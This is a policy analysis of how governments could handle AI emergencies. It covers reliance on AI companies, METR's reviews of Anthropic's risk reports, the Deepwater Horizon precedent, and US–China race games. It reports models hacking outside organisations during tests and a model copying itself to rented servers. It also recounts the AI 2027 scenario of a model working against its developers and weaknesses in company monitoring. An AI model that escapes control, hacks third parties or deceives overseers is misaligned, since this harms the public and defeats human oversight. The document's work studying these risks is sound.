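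Whether a government knows which advice to trust is the hardest ability to judge from outside, and the White House seems least settled about it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports an official's view that AI companies have the most expertise. Some officials also distrust the outside evaluators because they see them as too close to the companies. Their concern has some basis, because the field is small. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, helped to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. One of its lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

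An official who rejects everyone with ties to an AI company will have very few experts left. It would be more practical to ask advisers to declare their ties, have two of them examine the same evidence separately, and look closely at where they disagree. Government staff can do this without knowing more than either adviser, but they have to understand the disagreement.

### What has changed since 2024

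Wasil and colleagues used their three invented emergencies to look for gaps in the US government's readiness, and made ten recommendations. They didn't measure anything, so the recommendations are informed judgements. Later events have made few of them obsolete.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in December 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Interview AI companies' employees regularly | No public sign of a federal programme | Open |
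| Run a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency | California takes incident reports, but no federal equivalent is known | Mostly open |
| Put government inspectors inside AI companies | Anthropic's chief executive has proposed evaluators inside companies, but Congress hasn't required them | Open |
| Create an AI emergency unit | The Super Intelligence Force exists, but its announced job is mainly policy | Mostly open |
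| Increase expertise and awareness of threats | Officials worry more about AI, but CISA and CAISSI have lost people | Half closed |
| Write plans with agreed triggers | The 2025 AI Action Plan called for adding AI to incident procedures, but there is no public plan for an escaped model | Mostly open |
| Hold regular emergency drills | CISA and RAND have run exercises, but no regular federal programme is known | Partly closed |
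| Protect model weights from theft | This still depends mainly on the companies' own security | Mostly open |
| Say which agency is responsible for what | The June executive order names nobody to lead the response | Open |
| Coordinate with other countries | The Treasury Secretary saw an opening in September for safety talks with China | Partly closed |

Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look, because a government could have a secret plan or hotline. But a secret hotline wouldn't help employees who want to report a danger and don't know it exists. In the paper's loss-of-control scenario, some of the company's staff realise that the new model is a threat to national security but don't know whom to call.

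One gap has widened because developers no longer have to send safety-test reports to the Commerce Department. The paper expected officials to learn about dangerous models partly from those reports.

The most valuable recommendation may be to keep a list of AI and national-security experts that shows which of them have clearances. In the same scenario, the government's tasks for the first 48 hours include halting work on the model, securing its weights, and bringing these experts together. Officials can do the last of these only if they already have the list.

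### Hiring people who could work anywhere

Most American federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000. A frontier AI company may pay an experienced researcher several times that, much of it in shares. Governments can't match this and probably shouldn't try, but pay is only part of the problem.

Hiring a US federal employee takes about 100 days on average, and a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months. If officials started recruiting in January after a warning shot, their new expert might be able to read the secret files in October. Politics can also block an appointment. Burns had worked at two of the companies whose models the testing centre tests, which is just the experience it needs, but the Commerce Department dropped him before he had properly started. That may discourage other researchers from applying.

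AISI has done better at hiring. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with recruiting top technical people into government for less than companies pay, and point to the Civil Service Commission's support for urgent specialist recruitment. AISI has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. Its early hires included well-known people such as Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Good researchers like to work with other good researchers, and at AISI they could study unreleased models from several competing companies, which no single company can offer. If AISI lost its early access for longer than 17 days, it might therefore start to lose staff.

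The American centre had some of the same advantages. Christiano was its head of AI safety when Wasil and colleagues wrote their paper. A government can't stop people like him from leaving, but it could pay them for a few days' training a year and keep their clearances active, as armies do with reservists. It could also borrow staff from AI companies, though they might have to investigate their own employers. A reserve of 30 former officials and academics, with clearances and a rehearsed way to call them in, would cost far less than 30 permanent staff and could be at work within a day.

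## Relying on AI companies for knowledge and access

Even a government with excellent experts would need help from the company whose model was involved. If the developer had never released the model that copied itself to rented servers, officials would have no copy to test and no record of how it normally behaves. This could easily happen, because companies use their newest models internally before they sell them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an internal system, Model 2, which in July 2026 was slightly more capable overall than anything the company had released.

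### What only the company has

The developer of a closed model has its weights. If investigators obtained them, they could run the model on isolated machines, remove its safeguards and see whether it tries to escape again. Otherwise, they can only send questions to whatever version the company offers.

The developer also has the logs, though it may not know what is in them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs and found three cases of its models hacking outside organisations, but the search missed some runs that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missed runs in August while assembling records for METR, and these contained a fourth case, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which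 Claude reviewed without finding anything else as serious. A government that seized all 481 million transcripts at the start of a crisis would probably need the company's tools and engineers to search them in time.

AI company staff know some things that aren't written down. The engineers who trained a model may remember that an earlier version tried something similar to what the current model is doing in the crisis. They also know how to switch the current model off completely, including which cloud companies host it and which internal teams run their own copies.

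### Four ways to get it

| Route | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Quick to set up, and companies may share things that no law requires | Either side can walk away |
| Seconded staff | They already know the systems and the people on the first night | They may be too loyal to one side |
| Contract | The government can pay for a guaranteed response | It covers only what the lawyers thought of |
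| Compulsion | It works on a company that refuses | It produces documents and shutdowns more easily than candid advice |

The United States relies mainly on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the government's testing centre access to major new models before and after release. Executive Order 14409 added another voluntary scheme in June 2026. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the final text as even weaker than an earlier version, which also relied on voluntary sharing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more positive, because the order creates a government benchmark that a compulsory system could use later. But agreeing to have a model tested doesn't oblige a company to respond immediately in an emergency.

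The administration reportedly settled the scheme's details in early August without publishing them. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers were criticising an "ad-hoc" strategy while technology companies suggested ways to keep federal contracts going. The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who can see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Some secrecy is reasonable because a list of a model's weaknesses would help attackers, but state emergency offices can't plan around promises they haven't seen.

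*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. OpenAI launched the model more widely only after the administration gave its approval in July. The think tank is liberal and critical of President Trump, but these events support its argument. Companies that fear an order could cooperate more in an emergency, or they could learn to tell officials as little as possible.

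Governments could place officials inside AI companies, much as bank supervisors already work inside large banks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit, "employee-like access". The team has six people, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An official who had spent months at a company would know whom to contact in an emergency, but after several years might also have started to see every problem from the company's side.

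A contract could require a named engineer to answer within an hour and set a penalty for failing to, but it would still depend on a working relationship. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that while the administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, other federal agencies were eager to use the company's Mythos model and were waiting for the White House to explain whether they could.

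A government order can shut down a model within hours, as the June order to Anthropic did. But a company under orders will have its lawyers check every answer, so orders work better as a backup than as the usual way to get advice.

### CISA's exercises and playbook

CISA practised working with AI companies twice in 2024. In the first exercise, which lasted four hours in June, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry discussed how to respond to a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system, according to CISA. They met at a Microsoft office in Virginia, and participants included OpenAI, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says the second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

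CISA had promised the playbook by the end of 2024 and published it on January 14, 2025, six days before President Trump took office. The playbook, which is voluntary, lists what a company should tell CISA about an AI incident and explains how CISA can pass the information on. A 2015 law provides most of the legal protection for companies that share such information, but Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. CISA isn't known to have updated the playbook.

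The playbook would help in the water attack because it gives the water companies and the model's developer a common list of facts to exchange. It would help much less with a biological attack or an escaped model, since neither is an ordinary cyber incident.

### What METR could and couldn't confirm

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside expert can establish about a company. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently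 ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

For this October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. That was enough to test the argument and find weaknesses the public couldn't see. After reading examples missing from the public version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than its published evidence suggested. But they couldn't search Anthropic's logs for examples the company had left out of both versions.

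METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk of AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports. The public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. An official who had read only the public report would have been too confident that the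 figure was below two.

More access also meant the public could check less of the evidence. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. Government staff with the right clearances could presumably read such evidence, but they might still not know what to conclude. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. A deeper problem, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

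Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR does seem to review Anthropic's work critically. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The objection about authority is stronger, because an evaluator that the company can remove at any time is in a weak position during a crisis.

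These reviews also took months. METR published its two judgements 97 and 113 days after July 15, the date Anthropic's report describes. An evaluator already working inside the company could answer some questions on the first night, such as which logs exist and who can search them, but would be unlikely to reach a confident verdict overnight on whether the model is safe.

### When the adviser caused the crisis

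After an AI model escaped, the company responsible would be the government's best source of information and would also have the most to lose from disclosing it. Its executives would be thinking about lawsuits, customers and the share price. They could mislead officials without lying, for example by describing a dangerous behaviour as a configuration error or by recommending the fix that let them keep selling the model.

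Anthropic has already had trouble with this. It told Congress in a letter that its models' hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records a critic's complaint about the letter. The company later walked the letter back, and Dario Amodei agreed that it "could have been handled better". Anthropic had in fact connected test models to the open internet by mistake. This explains how the models could reach real organisations, but not why they attacked them.

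Officials may learn little from a company's assurance that an escape is contained. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that it is. They guess that the company would say "contained" 95% of the time if this were true and 60% of the time if it weren't, because its engineers might have missed some copies. Hearing "contained" should then raise their estimate only to about 61% (0.95 / 1.55). Hearing "not contained" should lower it to about 11% (0.05 / 0.45), so bad news from the company is much more informative than good news. Officials could be more confident if cloud companies then searched their own servers and found no copies. If such a search would find none 90% of the time when the escape was contained and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the estimate after both reports would be about 88%.

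The second source is useful only if the company didn't choose it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still depend on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. It proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. In an emergency, a government could use the list of accredited auditors to pick an evaluator within minutes.

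When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates an air crash, it lets the company that built the aircraft send engineers to help examine the wreckage. It excludes the company's lawyers and alone decides the probable cause. The board can therefore use the manufacturer's knowledge without adopting its conclusions. AI investigators could copy this by asking the developer for logs and explanations of how its systems work, while government staff decide what happened.

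### What happened with BP in 2010

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill is a useful precedent because the US government had to rely on the company it was investigating. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people, and oil began pouring from BP's well about 1,500 metres below the surface. The government had no equipment that could close a well at that depth. When people demanded that it remove BP from the response, Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral in charge, asked what he would replace the company with.

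Officials also had a poor idea of how much oil was escaping.

| Date in 2010 | Official estimate, in barrels a day |
|---|---|
| April 24 | 1,000 |
| April 28 | 5,000 |
| May 27 | 12,000 to 19,000 |
| June 10 | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| June 15 | 35,000 to 60,000 |
| August 2 | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 |

BP had a reason to prefer low estimates of the flow, because the law allowed a fine of up to $1,100 per barrel, or $4,300 for gross negligence. Even at the lower rate, a flow of 62,000 barrels a day instead of 5,000 added about $63 million a day in possible fines. In 2012, BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress and admitted giving it false and misleading information about the flow. Its own engineers' estimates had been much higher. The government's final figures weren't perfect either, as a judge later put the total about a fifth lower.

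Outsiders estimated the size of the leak more accurately once they had some of the evidence. In May, after pressure from Congress, BP released underwater video of the leak. Steven Wereley, an engineer at Purdue University, used it to estimate a flow of about 70,000 barrels a day. The government then formed its own group to measure the flow, led by Marcia McNutt, the head of the US Geological Survey. Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, brought in scientists from the national laboratories. After BP's attempt to plug the well with heavy mud failed in late May, Chu's team questioned BP's plans much more closely, and BP needed the government's approval for important steps.

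The team was most useful after BP closed a new cap over the well on July 15. The pressure inside was lower than expected, which could have meant that oil was leaking underground and might burst through the seabed. BP wanted to keep the cap closed, but several government scientists wanted to open it. Overnight, Paul Hsieh, a government groundwater expert, built a model of the oil reservoir from a mobile-phone photograph of the pressure readings. He showed that an intact well could produce these readings if the reservoir had partly emptied. Because of his analysis, the government had its own reason to accept BP's advice. It kept the cap closed, and the well held.

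The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Chu's scientists arrived about three weeks after the explosion, but an escaped model could reach four countries by the second day, so an AI team would have to exist beforehand. Hsieh could apply decades of established science to an oil reservoir, but AI researchers have much less to draw on when working out why a model acted as it did, and even its developer may not know. Unlike oil, a human attacker or a capable agent might also respond to attempts to stop them. The Oil Pollution Act required BP to pay for the clean-up and work under federal direction, but no American law puts an AI developer in that position.

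It took 87 days to stop the oil flowing in the Deepwater Horizon spill. An AI crisis could be much easier to stop, because the company that developed a hosted model can switch it off within hours if no copy is outside the company's control.

### The companies' own plans

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately planning for the public and political reaction to a catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its exercises don't treat such scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

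Much of this planning seems to be about politics. The companies test worst-case scenarios, but according to Curi they focus mainly on educating members of Congress, because they want to influence the laws that would follow a crisis. It is sensible for a company to think about this, and legislators do need to understand AI, but officials should know that the people advising them on the first day may also have a legislative agenda ready. Officials should ask to see each company's operational plans too, which should include the names of the people who can shut down a model and its method for finding unauthorised copies.

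### Why partnership may be the only realistic option

The argument for working closely with the companies is mainly practical. The government's testing centre has a small budget and no permanent director. Officials can't reproduce the companies' knowledge during a crisis, and a new model could make much of that knowledge obsolete within months. The company usually wants to end the crisis too. If officials start with threats, its engineers may spend the first hours talking to lawyers instead of looking for the escaped copies of the model.

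This is a strong reason to work with the company in the first hours, but not to let it decide how serious the crisis is. Officials can also consult its competitors, as they consulted other oil companies in 2010. A competitor might exaggerate the danger for its own benefit, but its engineers would know which questions to ask.

Governments and AI companies could agree on the important terms in advance. Government investigators would receive the logs at the same time as the company's own team, and a government engineer would confirm any shutdown. Neither side could end the agreement during an emergency. An official could test the agreement by calling the company at 3 am on a Sunday and asking it to switch off a test model.

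## Whether a crisis would push the United States and China to race

A government can practise emergency phone calls with an American AI company, but practising them with China requires China's agreement. If the gang behind the water attack turns out to be using a Chinese model, some American officials will want to punish China, and others will want its help with the servers. Their advice will depend on whom they blame, as Smith and colleagues found in the Robot Insurgency exercise. The crisis could also affect relations between the two countries for years. It could start an arms race, in which each side speeds up and takes more risk because it expects the other to, or it could persuade both to slow down.

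### How a crisis could start a race

The most obvious reason the two countries might race is fear of falling behind. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, all as good as the top 1% of their profession. He warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, might suddenly give one country a decisive "wonder weapon". A crisis would make that fear more concrete, because officials who had just watched AI agents stop eleven waterworks would wonder whether a rival's agents could stop a hundred.

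Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed in a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous move. Volunteers in a game may not behave like governments, but the result suggests that the country that thinks it is losing may be the greater concern after a crisis.

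Blame can have a similar effect. If the United States wrongly accuses China of an attack, Chinese leaders may conclude that restraint won't protect them, because the Americans will treat them as attackers anyway.

In a crisis, each government has good reasons to hide what its best models can do and where they are weak. The other government then has to guess, and cautious military planners usually overestimate a rival's capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks, and that racing makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

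Short deadlines also favour actions a government can take alone. The US government got two models withdrawn in June with a single letter, and it could restrict exports to China almost as quickly. An agreement to slow down requires the other side's consent and some way of checking compliance, which could take months to negotiate.

### How a crisis could end one

A crisis could also show both governments that they face the same danger. If an escaped model is spreading through servers in both countries, neither gains much from being a few months ahead. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds accumulating risks, such as misuse and misalignment, to a series of models of the AGI race. Root finds that these shared risks could create conditions for the two sides to cooperate against the spread of dangerous AI.

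A common opponent could help too. American and Chinese police could both want to arrest a gang that attacks hospitals in both countries. Chinese officials would find it harder to see an escaped American model as a common opponent, because they might consider it an American attack, or at least the result of American negligence.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the British think tank Chatham House, explains why it might take a crisis to bring the two governments together. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and sees little reason to restrict them by treaty. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. The paper argues that a crisis could create a narrow opening for an agreement by forcing quick decisions and weakening the people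 who would normally block one. Short deadlines can therefore push the two countries toward either racing or cooperating, depending on whether somebody has already drafted an agreement.

### A game with two players

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how these pressures interact. Each country chooses either to race or to restrain itself by testing its models properly and accepting a slower pace.

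| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 10 each | United States −20, China 6 |
| **United States races** | United States 6, China −20 | 0 each |

Let *p* be the probability that the other country restrains itself. The expected payoff from restraint is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20. The expected payoff from racing is 6*p*. Restraint is better only when *p* is above 20/24, or about 0.83. Although both countries would prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, a government that is 75% confident that its rival will show restraint still has a higher expected payoff from racing.

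A crisis can change the payoffs as well as the level of trust.

| Lesson that leaders draw from the crisis | Change to the payoffs | Restraint is better when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Above 0.83 |
| Falling behind is disastrous | Restraining alone costs 50 instead of 20 | Above 0.93 |
| Racing causes terrible accidents | Racing together costs each side 30 | Anything |
| Both of the above | Both changes | Above 0.83 |
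| The winner takes everything | Racing alone is worth 15 instead of 6 | Never high enough |

If each country loses 30 when both race, each does better by holding back, whatever the other does. A country that holds back gains 10 instead of 6 if its rival also holds back, and loses 20 instead of 30 if its rival races. The outcome therefore depends on the lesson leaders draw from the crisis, even if they agree on every fact about it.

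If the two governments learn both that falling behind is disastrous and that racing causes accidents, the threshold returns to exactly 0.83. The exact match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but the two lessons would push the threshold in opposite directions with other numbers too. A very frightening crisis could therefore leave both governments behaving as they did before, because it made both racing and restraint look worse.

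Researchers disagree about which version of the game is realistic. RAND compared the AGI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, as in the table's last row. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the same view to people who favour racing, and rejects it. It argues that they overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the risks, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. The game misses this last effect because it treats *p* as fixed. An American decision to race would lower *p*, because China would see at least some of it.

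*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race as a trust dilemma, which fits the original payoffs. Each side would restrain itself if it were sure enough that the other would too. Inspections are the obvious way to provide that assurance, but AI is unusually hard to inspect. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one running a chatbot for customers. Inspectors would have to see more of what happens inside, where they might learn military or commercial secrets. If inspections reveal too much, a government may prefer to race.

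The accident payoff also assumes that accidents happen only if both countries race. Suppose instead that each country that races causes 15 units of expected damage to both. Each side still loses 30 if both race, but a country that races alone now loses 9 (6 − 15), and one that restrains alone loses 35. Restraint is then better only when *p* is above about 0.21. A government that is certain its rival will race should now race too, since restraint wouldn't protect it from the rival's accidents.

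*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the standard advice from investment theory, to wait when a mistake would be very damaging, is weaker when the damage is shared, because a country that waits may suffer the catastrophe anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues instead that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It compares a complete pause with a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and includes the harm to the loser of living under the winner's power. Both papers take the shared danger seriously, so their disagreement is partly about how bad it would be to come second.

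### An older model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential early model of an AI race. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

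A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, and with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, this gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. The paper's formulas give these results for two teams when *µ* is 1:

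| What the teams know | Disaster risk with enmity of 0.5 | Disaster risk with enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 50% |
| Their own skill | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and aren't forecasts. A crisis could change both factors in the table, because blame would raise enmity and an investigation might reveal how good each country's models are. If both countries already knew each other's abilities, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 would increase the risk from 42% to 67%.

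The surprising result is that a race is safest when skill levels are unknown. When everyone's skill is public, a team with a narrow lead knows that it could lose by being careful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that information can also reduce the danger. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but drastically cut safety if they learn that they are close. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. So a report showing that China was two years behind might calm American officials, while one showing a gap of two months could alarm them.

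Another limitation is that the teams in the older model choose their safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points this out and instead studies developers who compete over time, share the risk of disaster, and can have internal models that rivals don't see until later. Real governments can likewise slow down a little, watch what happens and respond, but this works badly if they can't see each other's best models. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that hidden capabilities also make a slower pace harder to sustain in a related two-firm model.

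Gan's model is about companies, but it helps explain why restraint by one country may achieve little. In the main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from forecasters, so the size of the drop is only illustrative. If only one company follows the slower pace, its rivals slow down partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

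### What participants chose in exercises

The best evidence that people draw different lessons from the same crisis comes from RAND's Two Moonshots exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI.

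Participants all had the same briefing, but they disagreed about how to deal with China depending on which risk worried them more. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage also wanted the government to bypass its normal procedures.

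Participants in Cyber Surprise, another exercise whose results RAND published in March 2026, favoured an aggressive response to a Chinese advantage. In May, RAND helped to run a "cyber surprise" exercise at a retreat with senior security officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff and leaders of AI companies, according to Sunnylands (2026), which hosted the retreat. The retreat was about securing American leadership in AI, so its participants already had a reason to think in terms of winning.

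The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, combined the two fears in a single scenario. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington on April 8, 2025. Participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, or foreign actors, including China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company. They then saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and learned that China might have discovered AGI.

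The institute reports that the teams struggled to verify intelligence and choose a proportionate response, but does not say whether they moved towards a race. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. If he is right, the first team to suggest something specific could have a lot of influence, and military planners may well have more specific suggestions than diplomats.

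Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) give a similar warning based on longer games. They drew on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, held over four years. They found that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. These findings come from facilitators' observations, not a controlled experiment.

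None of these exercises can show what Chinese leaders would do. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that tried to provide a more realistic opponent. A bipartisan group played the American side and an AI agent played Beijing in a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. The designers trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Training on past attacks may make the agent good at planning another one, but it gives the agent little chance to learn when Chinese leaders would compromise.

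### The *AI 2027* scenario

The best-known story of how a crisis could force a choice about whether to race is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models, and a Chinese competitor stays close behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that their newest model is working against them, and somebody leaks the evidence to the press.

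A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model, and it fears that a pause would let China take the lead. In one ending, the committee keeps using the model, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down, replaces the model with safer ones and later reaches an agreement with China. The leak is a warning shot, and the two endings correspond to the two lessons in the payoff table.

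Some critics attacked the timeline. Ali Farhadi, who led the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* that the forecast didn't seem grounded in scientific evidence. AI's rapid progress since then has weakened this objection, but it doesn't help much in predicting how a committee would vote. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If defences also improved quickly, coming second would be less dangerous, so a government could show more restraint.

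Telling such stories could itself do harm. *ai race*, an entry in an online wiki used by the effective altruism movement, warns that public leaders and intellectuals may hinder cooperation by describing AI as a winner-take-all contest. This is a reason for officials to read both endings, since one includes a deal with China, but not a reason to suppress a scenario that its authors think is plausible.

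### Deterring each other by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that fear of sabotage could prevent a race. If one country began a project that might give it dominance over the others, its rivals could disable the project, for example with a cyberattack. Knowing this, no country would start. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and compares it to nuclear deterrence. It says that it is describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

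The threat of sabotage could escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, poisoning a model, and in extreme cases destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. The precedents it cites include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. It says stability would require each side to see enough of the other's AI work and to be able to sabotage it.

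The game shows how demanding this is. In the version where racing alone is worth 15, racing is always better if secret projects can't be stopped. Now suppose each country has a 75% chance of noticing a secret project and an 80% chance of disabling one it has noticed, which gives a 60% chance of stopping it (0.75 × 0.8). If a stopped project leaves both sides with 0, racing alone is now worth 6 and restraining alone is worth −8, so restraint is better when *p* is above about 0.67. But if each chance is only 50%, a quarter of secret projects are stopped, and racing is better at any level of trust.

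This calculation leaves out the most serious objection, that sabotage could start a war. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, which is fairly easy to recognise. MAIM would require a government to attack because of what a rival's data centre might produce, and the rival might deny that it was building anything dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* also finds weaknesses in relying on sabotage as a deterrent.

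Threats of sabotage would be especially dangerous during an AI crisis. If a Chinese model malfunctioned and damaged a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing would have to consider whether the Americans had poisoned the model. The more openly the two countries had threatened sabotage beforehand, the more plausible this would seem. Such threats might therefore discourage secret projects in calm periods but also make accidents look like attacks.

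### What the two governments did in 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic blamed a hacking campaign on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The case partly tests whether blaming China leads to tougher policy. A commentary in Just Security called for better defences and for controls on the spread of AI abilities that would make such attacks more powerful, partly to protect America's technical lead.

But weeks after the attacks, the administration authorised sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip better than any Chinese AI chip, as *Never let a Good Sputnik Moment go to Waste* complains. On the day of the decision, a cybersecurity school with military ties at Beihang University in Beijing invited bids to rent H200 computing power. The government would hardly have approved the sales if fear of China had controlled policy. Commercial interests and trade negotiations also matter, and a moderate cyberattack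 may not outweigh them.

By late 2026, policy had moved in the other direction. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using overseas data centres to access Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

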